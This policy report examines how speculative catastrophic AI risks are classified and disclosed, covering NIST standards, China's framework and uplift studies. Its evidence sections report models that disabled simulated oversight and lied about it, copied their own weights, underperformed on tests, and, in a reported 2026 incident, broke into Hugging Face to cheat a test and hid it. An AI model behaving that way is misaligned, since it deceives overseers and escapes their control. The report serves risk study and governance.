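# Classifying and disclosing speculative catastrophic risks from advanced AI before deployment

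## Speculative risks, measured risks and the documents that disclose them

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build the most capable ones, often called frontier models. Many researchers, and some of these companies, think such models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large economic loss. For instance, a model might help a few people make a biological weapon, or act against its developer's wishes in a way that nobody can stop, though neither has happened on a catastrophic scale.

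Before a model goes on sale, developers, lawmakers and standards bodies still have to decide which of these risks to list, how much evidence should trigger a safeguard, and what the developer must tell the public or a regulator. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what words mean, especially "risk" and "speculative".

### Probability, severity and confidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The report surveys the science and was written by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses much the same definition, as *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) explains. Some standards define risk differently. ISO 31000,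 the international standard on risk management, includes deviations for the better as well as the worse. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) uses the narrower definition instead.

Multiplying a risk's probability by its severity gives an expected loss, but that figure does not show how well anybody knows the probability. Suppose a country has 200 chemical plants of one design and 50 years of records, or 10,000 plant-years, in which inspectors counted 100 serious accidents that killed an average of 100 people each. The chance of an accident is 1 in 100 per plant per year, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or one death per plant per year. Suppose also that a panel of experts guesses that a new AI model has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, in each year of use, of helping somebody start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected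 loss is again one death per year.

A statistician can put limits on the first figure. With 100 accidents on record, the true rate very probably lies between 0.8 and 1.2 in 100, so the expected loss lies between about 0.8 and 1.2 deaths. Nobody can put such limits on the second figure, which rests on a panel's guess. If an equally qualified panel guessed 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 100 deaths a year, and if a third panel guessed 1 in 100 million, it would be 0.01. Ten years without a pandemic would hardly help to choose between these guesses, because even the highest one implies a 99.9% chance of that outcome.

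This affects whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose one costs as much as society would pay to prevent ten deaths a year. That is plainly too expensive for one chemical plant. For the AI model, someone who gave all three panels equal weight would estimate an average of about 34 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the highest guess, and would buy the safeguard. Someone who trusted only the middle panel would not. There is no accident record we could use to decide how much weight the pessimists deserve.

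The chemical plants present a *measured risk*, meaning that tests, trials or incidents provide evidence others can check. The pandemic is a *speculative risk*, which people infer from argument or extrapolation without an accepted measurement of its likelihood.

### What "speculative" can mean

A speculative risk under that definition can still be likely, though people often take "speculative" to mean unlikely. They may also use the word to mean that nobody has measured the harm, or that it depends on systems that do not exist yet.

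A large asteroid strike in the next decade is very unlikely but not speculative, because astronomers can estimate how often such strikes occur from craters and surveys of the sky. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. That risk was speculative because it had not been measured, even though the models already existed and the tests had not shown the danger to be small. According to Miller, NIST attributed the difficulty of estimating speculative risks to poor visibility into training data and immature measurement science.

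*Loss of control* is the category in law and policy for humans becoming unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing models showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. Such a risk may be remote today and quite likely once the abilities reach that level.

The distinction affects how to respond to a risk. If a harm is unlikely, the sensible question is whether the precaution is worth its drawbacks. If nobody has measured it, funding better tests may do more good than a rule. If the danger depends on a future system, a developer or government can specify in advance which capability would prompt them to act.

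### Misuse and misalignment

*Misuse risk* is the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. *Misalignment risk* is the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing objectives its developer did not intend. Both could result in the same damage, such as a disabled power grid, but they have different causes, and different evidence is relevant to each.

In a misuse case, a human has the harmful aim. An investigator needs to know the model's *uplift*, which is how much it improves that person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. A model that recites facts from a textbook gives little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. The investigator also needs to know whether people with such aims exist, whether they could get the materials, and whether the model's safeguards would stop them.

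Misalignment starts in training, where developers reward a model for behaviour that only approximates what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, human feedback made systems better at convincing the people who graded their answers, without making the answers more often correct. Neither result was intended. Evidence about misalignment therefore concerns a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, across situations its developers did not foresee. Ability alone is little evidence of misalignment, since a model with every skill needed to switch off a monitoring system may never do it.

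Misuse and loss of control overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. A system's capabilities also matter to both. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold at the same time for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so.

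### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

An *argument* can identify a danger before anyone has observed it. A familiar argument about misalignment is that a system pursuing a goal will usually fail to reach it if someone switches the system off, so a system that plans well enough will tend to prevent this, almost whatever its goal is. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised worries about losing control of machines. But each premise (that the system has a stable goal, and that it plans far enough ahead) needs its own evidence, and the argument does not establish how likely the danger is.

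Expert forecasts provide an estimate of a speculative risk, or at least a range. In the Delphi method, for example, organisers give a panel a series of questionnaires to seek a consensus. Experts have not reached a consensus on loss of control. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour first. Even if they agreed, their forecasts would not be measurements, because they have no past cases against which to check their judgement.

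In a *capability test*, testers give a model a task under set conditions, then observe and score the result. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on the steps a system would need to copy itself to new computers. The models performed strongly at obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other steps.

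Scores of this kind can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model can pass a multiple-choice test by using shortcuts, and in some experiments models did worse on tests of dangerous skills after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Tests also miss some problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between results before release and behaviour in the world the "evaluation gap".

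A *laboratory demonstration of behaviour* shows what a model does when it has a choice. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. These results prove that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use, where few people write "at all costs". The models also usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Leading models now often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

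*Controlled trials with people* measure more directly how much a model could help someone misuse it. In an uplift study, investigators isolate what the model adds by comparing how well people perform a task with the model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Investigators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks that need similar skills, and somebody must then argue that the tasks are similar enough. Misalignment has no real equivalent of this trial because the behaviour in question is the model's own. Evidence about misalignment therefore tends to come from either laboratory tests or actual incidents, with little in between.

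A *real incident* is the strongest kind of evidence, and investigators can study smaller events and near misses without waiting for a catastrophe. The most discussed one took place in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents were taking an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, used stolen or compromised credentials, and were looking for the answers to the test. Two OpenAI models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that had not yet been released. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat and had then altered their answers to hide it.

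Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in that role he said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That is a large change from the February assessment, whose evidence ended in December 2025. His statement does not establish that loss of control has occurred. The February report uses the term to mean that no clear path back to control exists, and people did stop the Hugging Face attack. The UN panel's definition is looser and covers any situation where humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and its members argued that eventually stopping one attack gives no assurance about the next, as Hindustan Times reports. On either definition, the incident is good evidence that agents will break rules without being told to, but poor evidence about the odds of mass death, because it is one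 event, it arose in a cybersecurity exercise, and the harm was far smaller.

The ranking is rough. A careful capability test can be worth more than a small trial with a poor substitute task.

### The evidence dilemma

Strong evidence about AI risks takes time to gather, and AI models change quickly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early on weak evidence, it may entrench an ineffective or harmful rule, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society exposed to those risks in the meantime.

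Some early rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer when answering, so the amount of training computation became a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Waiting to legislate is also a problem, because major legislation typically takes years to draft and pass, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. If a legislature began work only after a disaster, the models it set out to regulate would be several generations old by the time the law passed.

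Developers can decide how to respond to a risk before the evidence arrives. Many have made "if-then commitments" to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a *capability threshold*, a described level of ability. Developers went further in 2025 when they released models with extra biological safeguards. They had not shown that the models crossed the threshold, but they could not rule it out, so they acted as though the models had. This approach, called *precautionary classification*, shifts the burden of proof so that uncertainty counts in favour of the safeguard.

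If a model is restricted whenever its developer cannot rule out a catastrophic risk, the outcome depends on how hard the developer has looked. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, so a strict version of this approach would heavily restrict harmless models and the scientists who use them. A looser version would leave the developer to judge when its own doubt is serious enough to count. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

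Disclosure is a less burdensome form of early action. A duty to publish test results blocks no product, and it produces some of the evidence whose absence caused the dilemma. Disclosure also works for risks whose probability and consequences nobody can measure. Barrett and colleagues told NIST in 2023 that a developer can still document the steps it took to identify and reduce such a risk, in a form that an auditor can check. A reader of that document learns whether the developer followed its process, but not necessarily whether the process was good enough.

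### Four documents and their readers

Four kinds of document carry most of what developers disclose about catastrophic risk.

| Document | Reader | Timing | Why developers issue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The public | Ahead of particular models, with later revisions | Began as a voluntary practice; some laws now require it |
| System card | The public | Usually at a model's release | Industry custom |
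| Model Report | The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI | Before the model goes on the EU market | Commitment under the EU Code of Practice |
| Transparency report | The public | When the developer deploys a frontier model | California law |

A *frontier safety framework* is a policy in which a developer explains which severe risks it assesses, where it sets capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but they set different thresholds and tested at different intervals. Many also promised to assess *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Some base their risk tolerance on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what existing models and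 other technologies already pose. By that measure, a model can become more acceptable simply because a competitor has released an equally dangerous one.

A *system card* is a developer's account of how it trained a particular model, how the model performed in tests and what its limits are. Outsiders can compare the card with the framework to see whether the developer did what it promised, but only as far as the developer has chosen to publish the results. Developers keep much else private, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a full description of a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities could help someone build a weapon.

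A regulator can receive material that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish, which is one reason to have a separate *Model Report* for the AI Office. Only companies that sign the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to writing one; more than two dozen had signed by December 2025. The *transparency report* under California law is public. Bengio and colleagues use "transparency report" more broadly, for any account of a company's risk management, including those that companies submit under a G7 reporting scheme.

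### Internal use and public release

Three of the four documents are due around the time a model reaches customers. That timing makes sense for misuse by outsiders, who ordinarily cannot use a model until its developer releases it. Release can also happen in stages. A developer may start with a small group of users, keep the model on its own servers and watch for abuse, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

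Misalignment risk begins before release, because developers first run new models inside the company, on tests and on their own research. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. A model in internal use may have access to computing power, code and other agents, which makes loss of control easier. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was at this stage. A system card published on release day comes too late to warn anyone about such an incident, so outsiders would have to rely on the framework or on a legal duty that applies during internal use.

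## Which risks NIST and other standards bodies list

Standards bodies publish agreed methods for tasks such as making screws and managing risk. Following them is usually voluntary, but customers may write a standard into contracts, auditors may check against it, and a court may treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Omissions from an AI risk standard therefore matter, because a company can comply fully without ever examining a risk the standard doesn't list.

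### The twelve risks in NIST AI 600-1

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for managing them. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST in 2023 to write the profile as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January of that year.

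By July 2024, when the final version appeared, people had already seen most of these harms. Models often made up legal material, an example of what NIST calls "confabulation", or false statements presented with confidence. Image generators underrepresented women and racial minorities in pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. A synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and briefly pushed the stock market down.

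The list is in alphabetical order, so weapons that could kill millions of people come just before confabulation, and nothing in the order tells a company which risk to worry about most. A footnote suggests one way to sort the risks by their cause:

| Cause | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malfunction of the model | Confabulation; dangerous or violent recommendations; data privacy; harmful bias and homogenisation; value chain and component integration (using other people's data or software without proper checks) |
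| Misuse by people | Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; data privacy; human-AI configuration (such as trusting a system too much); information integrity (such as disinformation); information security (such as hacking); obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Harm to society at large | Data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

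NIST took these groups partly from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the forerunner of the report by Bengio and colleagues. The interim report discusses loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions, but NIST's malfunction group does not include it.

NIST said it covered risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and did not consider others, such as speculative risks from "more advanced, future" systems. It added that later versions might include more risks.

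NIST's wording does not distinguish between two meanings of "speculative". A risk can be speculative because nobody has evidence about it or because it depends on systems that do not exist yet. The unmeasured biological risk from models released in 2025 is speculative only in the first sense, and a reader could use NIST's sentence to argue for including or excluding such a risk.

### How misalignment dropped off the list

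The first public draft, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (April 2024), listed "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under human-AI configuration. The same entry covered deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems, as well as people relying too heavily on a system, becoming emotionally attached to it, or deliberately misusing it.

NIST's final definition of human-AI configuration, from July, keeps over-reliance and emotional attachment but drops misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour and deliberate misuse. NIST also added the sentence about speculative risks to a paragraph on unknown or hard-to-estimate risks that is otherwise almost unchanged from the April draft. That sentence would justify leaving misalignment off the list, but NIST's overview of the risks gives no reason for removing it.

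The footnote that sorts the risks seems to be left over from the April wording. It still uses the April name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" for the risk listed in July as "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". Human-AI configuration is also still listed under misuse by people. That suited the April entry, which included misuse, but it fits poorly with the July definition, which is about trusting chatbots too much.

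NIST had invited comments on the April draft until 2 June 2024, and asked in particular whether it should sort the twelve risks into groups. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, asked NIST to add misalignment as a thirteenth risk. MIRI welcomed the entries on weapons and information security. It argued that misalignment needed its own entry because it calls for different measurements and precautions from the other problems under human-AI configuration, and because it can arise without any interaction between a person and the system.

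MIRI proposed splitting the subject between the existing entry on human-AI configuration and a new one. The existing entry would keep problems such as over-reliance, which can occur even with a system that has no goals. The new entry would cover unwanted goal-directed behaviour, deception, manipulation and power-seeking. MIRI attributed these to people's inability to steer AI systems precisely, rather than to any lack of ability in the systems. A misaligned model might perform very well at a task nobody set, unlike a confabulating model, which fails at the task it was given.

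MIRI acknowledged that existing systems lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. It also acknowledged that the risks "may seem speculative", but replied that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were monitoring them. This monitoring is weak evidence that the risks are real, because companies can monitor for something that never happens, but it is better evidence that a company can manage them in some practical way, which is the purpose of a risk-management guide.

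The weakest part of MIRI's proposal was its definition of misalignment as any case where a system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations. Nearly every failure on NIST's list would qualify, so a company would have struggled to tell which ones belonged in the new entry. Even confabulation would count, because nobody intends a model to invent court cases.

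MIRI also commented on a suggested action about documenting risks that an organisation cannot measure. It wanted the organisation to decide whether continuing was safe, and warned against quietly assuming that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. The final list has no entry for misalignment, and its evidence rule excludes many of the risks MIRI had in mind.

### Weapons and the evidence rule

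NIST's rule fits awkwardly with the first risk on its list, CBRN weapons, because NIST listed a future risk although the available evidence suggested that the present one was small. NIST wrote that generative AI may "in the future" make it easier for malicious people to get the knowledge, materials or tools for an attack. It cited recent studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine in planning biological attacks. It concluded that the models in those studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack, and it noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure.

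In its April draft, NIST reported that testers had got OpenAI's GPT-4 to give general information about unconventional weapons, including potentially vulnerable targets and companies that could build a weapon. NIST left this example out of the July passage on weapons but kept the risk and widened its title from "CBRN Information" to "CBRN Information or Capabilities".

An "evidence base" may only require that researchers have studied a risk, whatever they found. That would explain the weapons entry, because studies existed and people could repeat them as models improved. But researchers had also studied misalignment. MIRI's comment cited work on systems that learned goals their designers had not intended, and on models that told users what they wanted to hear. Those experiments had found mild forms of the behaviour, while the weapons studies had found little effect.

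The executive order may also explain why NIST kept weapons on the list despite the thin evidence. It defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety, and gave three examples of such a risk: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The order gave NIST equal grounds for including loss of control, but NIST AI 600-1 lists weapons and cyberattacks and has no entry for evading control. Where it quotes the order's definition, it stops just before the three examples.

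Severity does not separate the two risks either, since both could cause mass death. The clearest difference is that researchers can repeat an uplift study for each new model, but in 2024 there was no agreed test of that kind for misalignment. That would have been a defensible reason to leave misalignment out of a practical guide, but NIST gave a different one.

### Guidance on misuse in NIST AI 800-1

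On 26 July 2024, NIST released the final AI 600-1 and a draft guide for developers on misuse, as Miller notes. The guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1, came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST that worked on the most capable models. The institute released a revised draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), six months later.

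Both drafts cover only deliberate misuse, and a footnote in the 2025 version excludes accidental harms to public safety. The guide would not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. The 2024 introduction listed "deception and obfuscation" with weapons and cyberattacks among the things a model might help with, but the 2025 introduction omits it.

Within misuse, however, the guide explicitly includes harms that nobody has seen yet, whereas AI 600-1 does not. Before training a model, developers are to forecast what it will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. They then write "threat profiles". For example, a developer might imagine a small group that wants to make a toxin, list the steps the group would have to complete, mark those where a model could help, and describe the harm that would follow.

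For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, so the developer has to account for other tools the group could use and existing obstacles such as controls on materials. Once a model exists, the developer can begin with cheap automated tests. It can stop there if they show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but it should move to more expensive and realistic tests if the results are inconclusive or worrying. It should also ask a "red team" of testers to try to get past the safeguards as attackers would.

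The developer then judges the residual risk and decides whether to release the model, delay it or give fewer people access. The institute advised leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the model might pose in use, with a larger margin for risks that are "more severe or less certain". This advice calls for more caution when a risk is uncertain, whereas uncertainty was a reason to leave a risk out of AI 600-1. NIST therefore had guidance for speculative misuse, but its risk list included none for speculative misalignment.

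The institute acknowledged that no one could measure misuse well. A good score on one task may not predict performance on a closely related task, realistically imitating an attacker may be dangerous or unethical, and few methods can check whether safeguards will work in practice. In 2024 it had nevertheless told developers to set a threshold for each threat profile, beyond which they would consider the risk unacceptable. The 2025 draft drops this step. Developers instead match safeguards to expected capabilities, considering the organisation's own "risk tolerances", so outsiders have less to hold a company to.

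The last of the guide's seven objectives is disclosure. The 2025 draft recommends that developers regularly publish transparency reports, for instance with each major new version of a model. These are voluntary, unlike the reports of the same name that California law requires. A report should give the methods and results of tests before and after release, the safeguards in place, relevant facts about the training data, and how the company decided to release the model. The developer may hold back details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless, and share sensitive material only with national security authorities.

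The draft also recommends sharing threat profiles with other companies, reporting verified cases of misuse, and promising not to sue outside researchers who test a model in good faith. Developers do not have to send a report to any regulator before release. Because the draft covers only misuse, a developer could follow all of its advice on disclosure without publishing anything about misalignment.

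### Where the NIST documents stand in late 2026

The July 2024 text of AI 600-1 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) appears to be still in force. NIST's catalogue entry, updated in April 2026, still gives that text. NIST is revising the parent framework. It had released no new draft by April 2026, according to an unsigned online tracker, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes would affect harms that AI 600-1 already lists but would not add speculative risks.

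The status of AI 800-1 is less clear because secondary sources disagree. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. An August 2025 update to *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI*, by the journalist Werner (2024), reported that NIST had finalised the guide in mid-2025. But a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), on the same website, still called it a draft.

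No NIST announcement supports the claim that the guide is final, and NIST normally announces final versions. A final version could be hard to spot, because NIST has begun using new numbers for some of its AI publications. For example, the draft on attacks against AI systems that NIST (2026) released in November is SP 2400-102. It is safest to treat the January 2025 text as a draft and as the latest version.

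NIST has since addressed part of what it left out in 2024. In October 2026, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, so they apply well before a model goes on sale.

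The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident it is the target. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's resulting actions do not count. Events that nearly became control incidents are "near-misses".

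This definition is easier to apply than MIRI's. An investigator can decide whether a control incident has happened by comparing what the agent did with what its operator allowed, without deciding whether the agent had a goal of its own. As described publicly, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would qualify if nobody told the agents to break in. The definition leaves out a model that has unintended goals but has not yet acted on them, the case that most worries people who study misalignment.

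Under the practices, a developer should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and make any legally required reports. After that, the agencies invite the developer to tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near-misses, including what the agent did without permission and why. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance.

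In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. This work concerns what to do when something goes wrong, and NIST has not added misalignment to the list of risks that a company should assess beforehand.

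### Whether standards should wait for evidence

There are good reasons for a rule like the one in AI 600-1. Testing and paperwork take time, and a company that spends that time on a danger nobody can measure has less left for harms already happening to its users. Auditors also need something to check. If a standard told companies to "address loss of control" without naming a test, a careless company might produce much the same document as a careful one.

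In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and co-authors argued that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks. They wanted policymakers to pay particular attention to marginal risk and attributed much of the disagreement about AI policy to a lack of knowledge. The group included researchers with very different views on how dangerous AI is.

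The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that policy should not rest on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with the path of an asteroid. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened and nobody has a theory that predicts it, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38%, and nobody can check which group is closer.

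This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on such a number. If a law banned models with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, a model's legality would depend on which forecasters were chosen. The objection is weaker against listing a risk, because a company can look for signs that a model evades oversight without first estimating the odds of extinction. NIST makes this difference harder to see by defining risk as probability combined with severity, so that a danger with no known probability hardly seems to count as a risk.

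In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to calls for evidence-based policy. They agreed that evidence is essential but argued that the available evidence is always a biased sample, because companies choose which results to publish, some harms are easier to measure than others, and unprecedented harms leave no record. Regulators who demand a lot of proof will therefore tend to keep neglecting the same kinds of risk. The researchers also noted that tobacco companies in the 1960s, and later fossil fuel companies, called for more evidence to delay regulation. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't settle whether waiting to regulate AI is wrong.

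The argument about biased evidence applies to a list like NIST's. If a standard admitted a risk only after somebody published evidence of it, and companies tested only for risks in the standard, nobody would look for an unlisted risk before release, and the first evidence might well come from an accident. In practice, however, several developers and outside researchers tested for misalignment without any prompting from NIST. But those companies were already concerned, and a standard has the most effect on companies that would otherwise do nothing.

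Both sides want regulators to help produce the missing evidence. In a 2025 article in the journal *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors called for more testing before release, more openness from companies, and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and his co-authors set out fifteen goals for regulators, all meant to help people find, study and debate the risks of AI. The disagreement that remains is about what to do in the meantime, when a risk is plausible and nobody has measured it. (EU law has a precautionary principle for such situations.)

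Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first version of their proposal in 2022, while NIST was still writing its main framework. They recommended that companies look for unintended uses and misuses of their systems, include in their risk assessments factors that could lead to a catastrophe, and report what they found. None of these steps requires estimating a probability.

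In its entry on weapons, NIST describes a danger that had not yet materialised, reports that studies so far had found little effect, and recommends continued monitoring. NIST could have written a similar entry for misalignment in 2024, saying that the evidence came from small experiments and that developers should keep testing. That would have given companies a reason to test for misalignment without anyone having to claim that the danger was likely.

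### China's framework and the ISO standards

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, separates risks that come from the technology itself from risks that come from using it. The second group includes AI making it easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also includes AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, with systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. NIST had declined to consider such speculative risks of more advanced systems two months earlier.

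Version 2.0, from September 2025, keeps this warning and gives it more weight. One of its guiding principles is to prevent a loss of control that could threaten human survival, and to keep AI under human control at all times. Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to mean that governments could no longer keep dangerous knowledge about weapons away from terrorists, which this report classes as a misuse risk.

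The framework puts loss of control on the agenda of Chinese companies and officials, but neither version is law. Neither specifies which test result would show that a model is becoming uncontrollable, what evidence should trigger a safeguard, or what a developer must disclose before release. Version 2.0 suggests grading risks by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, but a developer still has to decide what each grade means for a particular model.

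The main international standards leave each organisation to draw up its own list of risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published two relevant standards in 2023. One of them, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO 31000 to give advice on managing AI risk. An annex suggests possible sources of risk, such as a lack of transparency or a high level of automation, but organisations can add to these or decide that some do not apply.

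ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation decides which risks are acceptable, assesses its systems against those criteria, chooses safeguards and keeps records. It must also consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

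Under this approach, a developer that becomes worried about misalignment can add it to its assessment the same day, rather than waiting for a committee to revise a fixed list. But the approach also means that a certificate reveals little about speculative risks. A company that screens job applications and a company that trains frontier models could both hold a certificate, and the second could have earned it without ever testing whether its models evade oversight. To find out, a customer would have to ask for the risk assessment, which the standard does not require the company to publish.

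## How help with biological weapons went from speculation to testing

NIST included weapons in its 2024 list of AI risks although the available studies had found that AI had little effect, and researchers have kept testing that risk. The worry is that a model could help a novice the way an experienced colleague would, by explaining a procedure, spotting a mistake and suggesting what to try next.

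### Two early studies of planning and research

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was one of the first uplift studies. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use only the internet and 25 to use its GPT-4 model as well. Each person answered five research questions that together covered making and using a biological weapon. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

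Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Their answers were also slightly more complete, but they didn't finish any faster. None of these differences was statistically significant. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

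OpenAI set a stricter threshold for statistical significance for each comparison because it had made many, which raised the odds that one would look impressive by chance. It added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Whether the study found an effect therefore depends partly on a statistical choice. OpenAI had doubts about the usual choice because standard methods guard mainly against false alarms, and missing a real danger could do much more harm.

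With groups of 25, the study could detect only very large effects. Neither version of GPT-4 it used could browse the web. The students had the public version and lost time trying to get around its refusals, while the biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The gap between 0.25 and 0.88 is therefore poor evidence about which group a model would help more.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a red-team exercise at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams played attackers and planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges rated how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale.

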